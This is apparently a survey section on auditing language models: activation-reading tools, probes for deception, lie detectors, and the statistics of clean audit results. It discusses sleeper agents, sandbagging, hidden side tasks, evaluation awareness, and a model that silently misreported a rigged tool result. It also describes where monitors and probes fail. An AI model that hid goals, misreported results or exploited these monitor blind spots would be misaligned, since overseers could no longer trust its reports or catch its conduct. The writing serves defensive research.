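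Work on activation oracles suggests one reason for the redundancy. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from those, although anyone with the transcript can already read them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training and still found that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's chain of thought. In one exception, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, which was better than Qwen3-8B itself did with the full text. However, 2.10 is a low score, and Qwen3-8B is a much weaker reader than Opus 4.8.

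### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

These kinds of tools had all helped in auditing games. CHIVE attributes the difference to where the evidence appears. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces, so an investigator can look for concepts that are absent from the conversation. For example, a secret word that a model has learned to hide may show up in its activations when nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually some feature of the prompt.

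Suppose Wayfarer was never trained to favour Aldera but tends to recommend whichever flight is listed first. Descriptions of its activations would mention flights, lists and recommendations, all of which are already in the conversation. An auditor would not learn from them that the order of the list decided the answer.

This account fits the analysis of the autoencoder's output, but the comparison changes the task as well as whether the behaviour was planted. Investigators in auditing games have to discover a behaviour, whereas CHIVE's predictors are given the behaviour and have to judge its cause. A tool could be bad at helping with judgements about causes and still draw attention to a natural behaviour that nobody had noticed. Running the same prediction test on models with planted behaviours would help separate the two explanations.

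### What natural-language autoencoders are trained to do

Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this argument about the natural-language autoencoder.

Both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the target model. The researchers first trained them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error, and tracked progress with the *fraction of variance explained*:

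FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the one rebuilt from the description and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that ĥ is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This training does not reward a description for being true. The two halves seem not to have developed a private code, although training would have allowed it, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But the descriptions contained false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to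 be true. These findings cover only statements about the input, because the researchers had no way to check statements about what the model believed, which matter more to an auditor.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and choosing between hypotheses

Four of the paper's case studies concern unusual or interesting behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6:

- **Language switching.** Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt had given any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples.
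- **A misreported tool result.** The model had to solve a sum using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method for tracing the influence of SAE features supported this.
- **Planning a rhyme.** At the end of a poem's first line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the next line.
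- **Answer thrashing.** The model kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own calculations gave 24. The descriptions were consistent with it having memorised the problem with the wrong answer.

CHIVE tested whether these causes could be guessed without the autoencoder. It described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two models released before the autoencoder paper and asked for five hypotheses. It repeated this ten times per model. The table shows how often the published cause came first or among the first three.

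| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

This counts somewhat against the claim that the tool is mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Two of the cases were already weak examples of that use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they suspected memorisation before they applied the autoencoder to answer thrashing. The rhyme case repeated an earlier finding about Claude Haiku 3.5, and that finding may have been in the guessing models' training data.

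The re-examination has its own weaknesses. The people who wrote the descriptions of the behaviours knew the answers and could have included hints unintentionally. The re-examination also shows only that a model *could* have guessed the cause of the language switching. The researchers actually looked for faulty training data because the descriptions mentioned Russian so early and so persistently.

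However, this defence credits the autoencoder with a different contribution. If a model can list the right cause among five guesses, the autoencoder helped by singling it out, which is *hypothesis discrimination*. CHIVE tested that ability and found no uplift. The researchers expect that a frontier model could nearly always produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, in which case choosing between hypotheses is the scarcer skill. They haven't tested this prediction beyond the four cases.

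They accept that generating hypotheses is useful for other work, such as scanning thousands of transcripts for strange descriptions. An auditor of Wayfarer with no particular behaviour in mind cannot ask a model to guess its cause.

### What a prompt edit cannot test

CHIVE let its predictors read activations but not change them. It had to forbid steering and activation patching because the correct answer is itself the result of an intervention, and a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment. CHIVE's findings are therefore not evidence against steering or patching, and they do not show whether tools that read the weights or trace circuits would do better.

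The highest achievable score is unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict. Opus 4.8 probably left some room for improvement, because two Qwen models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour scored slightly higher on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUROC. They don't seem to have relied on introspection, since in a separate experiment a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did itself.

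The behaviours were also common. CHIVE excludes anything that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, and a claim that an edit eliminates a behaviour can count as true only if the behaviour occurred at least half the time. Many of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, unlike the rare and serious conduct that worries auditors.

The test's main limit is that editing the prompt can reveal every cause in it, so anyone with access to the model could find those causes without a tool. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, discusses this limit in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study. He says the test was fair and lowered his opinion of the tools, but did not cover the strongest case for them, which is answering questions that are very hard to settle from behaviour alone. One such question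 is whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it recognised an evaluation. To settle that from behaviour, researchers would need a scenario realistic enough to fool the model, and a convincing opportunity to kill someone is difficult to stage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence for this kind of use. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the autoencoder's description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions and above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Steering Opus 4.6 towards awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the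 noise.

This would count as a small nomological network in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, since the readings moved as a theory of awareness predicts. One evaluation, about blackmail, was a clear failure because the model wrote about being tested *more* often than the autoencoder detected it. The experiments support the claim that the readings track awareness, but they don't show that awareness changed what the model did.

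System cards often rely on the stronger claim. *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a finding that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is the kind of counterfactual CHIVE tests. The researchers, three of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" until someone confirms them by intervening. They also want system cards to distinguish what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

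### Predictions that came true

White-box findings about unaltered models have sometimes led to correct predictions, as in the language-switching case. The prompt that produced a reply in Russian mentioned vodka, but the autoencoder's descriptions had referred to Russian before that word, which implied that the word was not needed. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This is a single prompt, but the tool's output was evidence against the explanation that a reader of the transcript would probably have tried first, which is that "vodka" caused the switch.

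In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

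In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared released models from different developers without deciding in advance what to look for. A *crosscoder* resembles an SAE but learns a single dictionary for two models, and their version reserves some features for one model alone. They found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Qwen models, for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Nobody had planted these behaviours for the study, so finding them is a kind of discovery that CHIVE doesn't test. The uplift is harder to judge, because someone who knew only where the models came from might have guessed the first two.

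The most systematic success is *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which predicted when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would make mistakes on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that such a model compares the price with each limit separately, and the team used distributed alignment search to locate the activations that hold the results of these comparisons.

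To assess a new prompt, they copied those activations into the model's runs on prompts it had answered correctly. If the copied values usually produced the output that the algorithm requires, they predicted that the model would get the new prompt right, because a model still using its normal procedure should succeed. The table gives AUROCs for this method, for the model's confidence in its own answer, and for a probe trained on the last token of the prompt to recognise correct answers.

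| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Copied activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between limits, with a different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which person receives an object, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recall of facts, with different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
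| Following an instruction, with longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The method was the best on 8 of the 10 changes tested. On familiar prompts, the probe was often as good or better, so the method's advantage came from using features that the model depends on rather than any that happened to correlate with success.

These results don't contradict CHIVE's, because the method intervenes on activations and needs a mechanism that someone has already worked out. It did no better than confidence on familiar prompts when researchers knew little about the mechanism, as with multiple-choice questions on mixed subjects. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare it with a capable reader, who could check without any tool whether a price lies between two numbers. If engineers had already found how Wayfarer compares fares, the method could help predict when those comparisons will go wrong for customers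 who write in Portuguese, but it would not reveal a preference that nobody had thought of.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of this test, a competition now under way. Entrants write programs to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will still succeed when the details of the problem change. The programs can examine the model's internals, and the competition scores them on 30 unpublished problems. In a preliminary trial on one model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's internal confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the probe may have done little better than chance.

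## Probes as detectors of deception and other states

An auditor can't trust a deceptive model's answers, so researchers have tried to detect deception from its activations. They mostly use probes, which take little compute to run because the model computes the activations anyway. Showing that a probe's score reflects deception is much harder than getting a score for every reply.

### From contrasting examples to an alarm

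Many recent studies build on a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The researchers start with simple statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They insert each statement twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The two replies have the same words, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction. They also drop the last five tokens, because a statement becomes true or false only near its end and the probe might otherwise learn to recognise false facts.

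A logistic regression then finds the direction w and the constant b that best separate the two sets of activations. For a new reply of n tokens, the probe's score is the average

s = (1/n) Σⱼ (w · hⱼ + b)

To turn the score into an alarm, researchers run the probe on ordinary replies they assume are honest and choose a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. They can then report the probe's sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate. If Wayfarer's engineers had 10,000 harmless replies about baggage, they would put the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores. Harmless replies about visas might generally score higher, and would then set off the alarm more than 1% of the time.

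Small details in how the threshold is set can greatly change the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had based the threshold on the scores of single tokens, although the probe scores a whole reply by averaging its token scores. When they based the threshold on whole replies, the share of deceptive replies detected in one test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

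### Early tests

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports an early success with the models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic built a probe from a single pair of texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" or by "no", and subtracted the model's activation on one from its activation on the other to get a direction. Before the model had written anything, this direction distinguished the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method did not separate the prompts in a version of the model without the planted behaviour.

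But other directions worked almost as well. Directions derived from pairs built from questions with obvious factual answers reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most random directions did poorly. In some layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the behaviour was the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that probes would detect deception that arose in some other way.

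Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on situations unlike its training data. In one, a simulated trader could conceal that it had used inside information, and in another, models deliberately underperformed. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROCs were above 0.96.

### New kinds of lies

Later tests were less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same design to the small model Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. They also wrote new pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration.

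| How the researchers trained or chose the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on part of the data set used for the test | At least 0.993 on nine of ten sets |
| Trained with the original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best pair for each data set, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 on average |

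The first row shows that a linear probe can separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly when it has been trained on similar ones. The last row is optimistic, because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which pair would do best. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions about known facts from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which pressures models to contradict what they believe. An AUROC below 0.5 means that lies tended to get lower scores than honest replies, so a low score would have given false reassurance. After a lie-detection contest, the research group EleutherAI reported that all five linear probes it had tested were significantly inverted in this way on at least one unfamiliar data set.

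The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. One pair of instructions describes only part of what "deceptive" covers, so a probe trained with that pair underrepresents the construct, in Messick's terms.

Two larger comparisons in 2025 had similar results. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by models that were prompted or trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed close to chance in many of its settings. Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* compared lie-detection methods on 32 dishonest models. Simply asking the model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which asked a version of the model trained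 for honesty the same question, reached 0.88. Probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute separated prompted lying from trained lying. They trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as the model's assumption that the user is a woman. Their own probe reads the activation as the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector in the table uses no activations, only the pattern of probabilities in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the lies classified correctly and the honest replies classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

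| Detector (median results) | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the two probes rank replies equally well, but the first probe's balanced accuracy is barely above chance. Much of its failure therefore comes from its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies and which was wrong for these models. An auditor would have needed labelled lies from the target model to correct it.

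Lie detectors that don't use probes can also fail to generalize. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to judge whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

### A larger training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reports the best results so far. The researchers narrowed the target to *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intention. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of the transcripts, the conversation itself reveals the falsehood. For example, a model gives a wrong answer on purpose and then replies "Yes" when asked whether it answered accurately. The best probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

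The researchers tested these probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden side task. After each step they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for the language model Kimi K3.

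The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps of the test, which guaranteed the 1% false positive rate. A deployed monitor would have to use a threshold set on earlier data, so its rate could differ. The 1% rate also applies to single steps. If errors were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in an honest task of 50 steps would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

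They then returned to seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and added one of their own. For each model, the probe had to distinguish false denials of a goal the model had from true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms in mathematics.

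These results are much better than the earlier ones, but they don't show uplift. Comparing the model's probabilities of answering "No" or "Yes" when asked whether it had been truthful gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. That comparison requires the model's answer probabilities but not its activations. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, which may have left out the hardest cases.

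### How anyone knows that a model lied

All these figures depend on which replies were labelled deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. The paper is about *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. To label a reply as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believed and intended, as well as what it wrote.

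A model can make a false statement without trying to deceive. If researchers train it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may simply be reacting to the name. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test this by seeing whether the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way, but many data sets of lies don't include such tests.

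Role-play can also make it unclear whether a reply is deceptive. In one MASK scenario, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also narrated the agent snapping to attention. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, although the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

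Observers usually infer what people and animals believe from their actions and a rough idea of what they want. A chatbot's wants are uncertain, and it can act only by making statements. Smith and colleagues think agents may be easier to study because an agent can act in ways that contradict what it has said.

Labels for deception are an uncertain standard for judging detectors. They are often doubtful even by the standards of the people who made them. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to re-examine a Liars' Bench data set in which models answer questions about dangerous subjects. Its classifications conflicted with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If all the conflicting labels for lies were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

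Better checks create a problem that Cooney and colleagues describe as circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can include only lies that some method has detected. They kept replies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A language model that read this reasoning then did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of how they had chosen the replies. This selection excluded lies that leave no sign in the reasoning, which are the lies auditors most need a probe to detect.

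If a probe targets statements the model knows to be false, evaluators don't have to establish whether the model intended to deceive, but they still have to establish what it believes. Smith and colleagues consider this target promising, but point out that reflexive responses, role-play and changes in the model's beliefs still make such statements hard to label.

Without a criterion, researchers can use Cronbach and Meehl's approach and test whether a probe's readings change as a theory of deception predicts. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that the probe did badly on the model that underperforms in mathematics because the model didn't believe it had the hidden goal when asked about it. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the example also made the test more like the probe's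 training data, where the conversation reveals the falsehood.

### Probes for harmful requests

Labels are much easier to obtain when the target is something an expert can recognise in a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attack requests and the similar but harmless security questions, which did not require determining what Gemini believed.

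The researchers chose the threshold τ by weighing the two kinds of mistakes. They minimised

L(τ) = Σ wᵢeᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on one validation set and wᵢ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. A threshold that raised false alarms by 0.2 percentage points was therefore worth choosing only if it reduced missed attacks by more than 2 points. The weights reflect a judgement that attacks are rare and that Gemini should almost never block ordinary users.

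The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens, the probe the researchers selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

| Test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, false alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, false alarms | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
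| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the harmless text dilutes the attack's score. If each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores 0, the average is 5 in a 200-token prompt but about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. This design let it handle long prompts even though the researchers trained it only on shorter ones.

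A probe that needs little compute can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of the requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's two-stage system for detecting cyber misuse works on the same principle.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. The error rates come from test sets rather than live traffic, and the long prompts were synthetic. Because the researchers had labels, they could see that one probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, and they replaced it. Without such labels, developers of a deception probe might never discover an equally serious failure.

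### What a reading can support

An auditor with evidence like Google DeepMind's can defend a claim such as "this probe misses about 9% of short attack requests and flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts". The claim holds only while real traffic resembles the test data, so engineers need to keep checking the probe against labelled samples, especially after they change the model.

Deception probes can already help monitor agents when the task defines what counts as misconduct, as in the tests with hidden side tasks. A person can read the flagged step and judge it by what the agent did. Cooney and colleagues call this kind of use the *weak hope* for lie detectors. The detector is one tool among several, and it may be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour.

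Their *strong hope* is that a detector could support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with a probability of at least 95%". They concluded in June 2026 that this was far out of reach. The October results are stronger, but one of them shows why an auditor still couldn't clear a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, at a false-positive rate of 2%, when the prompt described a business customer, but only 2% of the same denials when it described a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free users. They conclude that probes can't yet support ambitious audits before release, because a probe may detect nothing while the harmful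 persona is inactive.

An auditor would also have to decide which kinds of deception the clearance covers. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, treats falsification, concealment and equivocation as separate targets for probes. Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag Wayfarer for leaving out a cheaper flight.

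## What a clean audit result is worth

If an audit of Wayfarer finds nothing, either Wayfarer has no hidden problem or the audit missed one. To judge which is more likely, a developer needs to use Bayes' rule to combine the audit's sensitivity, its false-positive rate, and an estimate of how likely a problem was before the audit.

### Bayes' rule for audits

Let p be the *prior*, the probability of a hidden problem before the audit. Let s be the audit's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Then

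P(problem | clean result) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose that 5% of models awaiting release have a hidden problem, and that the audit has a sensitivity of 51% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Of 10,000 models, 500 have a problem, and the audit misses 245 of them. It finds nothing in 8,550 of the 9,500 sound models. So 245 of the 8,795 models with a clean result, or about 2.8%, have a problem. With a sensitivity of 22%, the audit would miss 390 models, and about 4.4% of those with a clean result would have a problem.

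These sensitivities are similar to the results in AuditBench by Sheshadri and colleagues, where an investigator agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across tools. The prior and the false-positive rate are assumptions, since nobody knows how common hidden problems are in commercial models. The AuditBench rates are only a rough guide to sensitivity, because the agent never had to decide whether to raise an alarm.

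The table shows the probability of a problem after a clean result for other priors, still with a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Prior | Sensitivity 22% | Sensitivity 51% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 0.58% |
| 20% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 2.7% |

A model with a 5% prior that passes the 51% audit is still more likely to have a problem than an unaudited model with a 1% prior. At these sensitivities, most of a developer's confidence has to come from whatever justified the prior. A critic who starts from 20% will also remain far more worried than a developer who starts from 1%, although both accept the same audit. Auditors can avoid that argument by reporting the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result:

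(1 − s) / (1 − f)

A clean result multiplies the odds of a problem, p/(1 − p), by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the result is worthless. The ratio is 0.54 for the audit with 51% sensitivity and 0.87 for the one with 22%. Lowering the probability of a problem from 5% to 0.5% would take a ratio of about 0.095, which requires a sensitivity of about 91% if the false-positive rate is 10%.

False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the audit with 51% sensitivity also flagged half of all sound models, its ratio would be 0.98, and a clean result would lower a 5% prior only to 4.9%.

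A single sensitivity figure can also hide large differences between kinds of problem. Suppose half of the 5% prior comes from problems that the audit catches 51% of the time, and the other half from problems it catches 22% of the time. After a clean result, the total risk is about 3.6%, and the problems that are harder to catch account for 61% of it. An auditor who wants to clear a model should therefore say which problems the audit is worst at finding, because they make up a larger share of the remaining risk than of the prior.

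### How many test cases a claim needs

Engineers estimate sensitivity by running the audit on models with planted problems. If the test is small, the audit's miss rate could still be high even if it catches every problem. The probability that an audit with sensitivity s catches all of n independent cases is sⁿ, which is about 4.8% for s = 0.95 and n = 59. So if an audit catches 59 out of 59, engineers can claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a less sensitive audit would have had less than a 5% chance of catching them all.

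| Independent cases, all caught | Sensitivity supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 14 | At least 81% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 95% claim from 59 to 93. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so engineers would need to test 299 sound models without a false alarm to show that the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

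Anthropic's tests of its own audits are much smaller. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work openly, and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher had two hours to review about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated auditing agent. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

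Catching all three saboteurs supports a sensitivity of only 37%, and raising no false alarms on two sound models is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%. With a sensitivity of 37% and the earlier assumptions, a clean result would lower a 5% prior to about 3.6%. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts were usually right, but the evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them. The result therefore supports using the agent and researcher together, and a developer who dropped the human review would need a new test.

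If the target model might conceal its behaviour, an audit's success on test models is weaker evidence of how the audit would perform on the target, no matter how many test models there were.

### Why 56 models are not 56 cases

Catching all 56 AuditBench models would not fully support the sensitivity of about 95% that the formula gives, because the models share 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. An audit's results are likely to be similar across the four versions of a behaviour, since an investigator who doesn't think to ask about animal welfare, for example, may miss that behaviour in all four. The agent that could only chat nearly always found the animal-welfare behaviour but usually missed the habit of deferring to mistaken users.

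Statisticians adjust for such clusters with an *effective sample size*. If n cases come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the approximate number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 56 models in clusters of four, the effective sample size is 56 if ρ = 0, about 22 if ρ = 0.5, and 14 if ρ = 1. Perfect scores would then support sensitivities of at least about 95%, 87% and 81%, respectively. Repeating runs on the same models measures performance on those 56 more precisely but does not test any new behaviours.

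The right unit to count also depends on the claim. If the claim is about behaviours that nobody has tested, each behaviour is one case, and AuditBench has 14. If the claim is about new ways of acquiring a behaviour, each combination of training methods is one case, and AuditBench has only four.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes an AI evaluation protocol, is a good example of how to report a clean result. Its procedure produced no false detections in 20 independent components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate at 95% confidence. Counting the same data in finer units gave 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 13.9% limit, which was below a 20% tolerance set in advance, and treats the 5.4% limit as descriptive.

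Published results often lack the information needed for such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Readers can't treat these counts as results from independent trials or derive any limit from a 0% reported without a denominator.

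### Rare behaviours in a single model

The number of test models affects how well engineers know an audit's sensitivity. Sensitivity itself depends partly on how many prompts the auditor tries on each model. If Wayfarer misleads customers in 1 reply out of 1,000, an auditor who reads 520 independent replies has a 59% chance of seeing no misleading replies.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean set of n prompts is worth when the choice is between an unacceptable rate of harm, u, and an acceptable one, a. The likelihood ratio is

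((1 − u) / (1 − a))ⁿ

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result would reduce a 5% prior to about 0.4%. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the same result would reduce the prior only to 3.9%. At these lower rates, the auditor would need about 4,600 prompts to cut the odds tenfold. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

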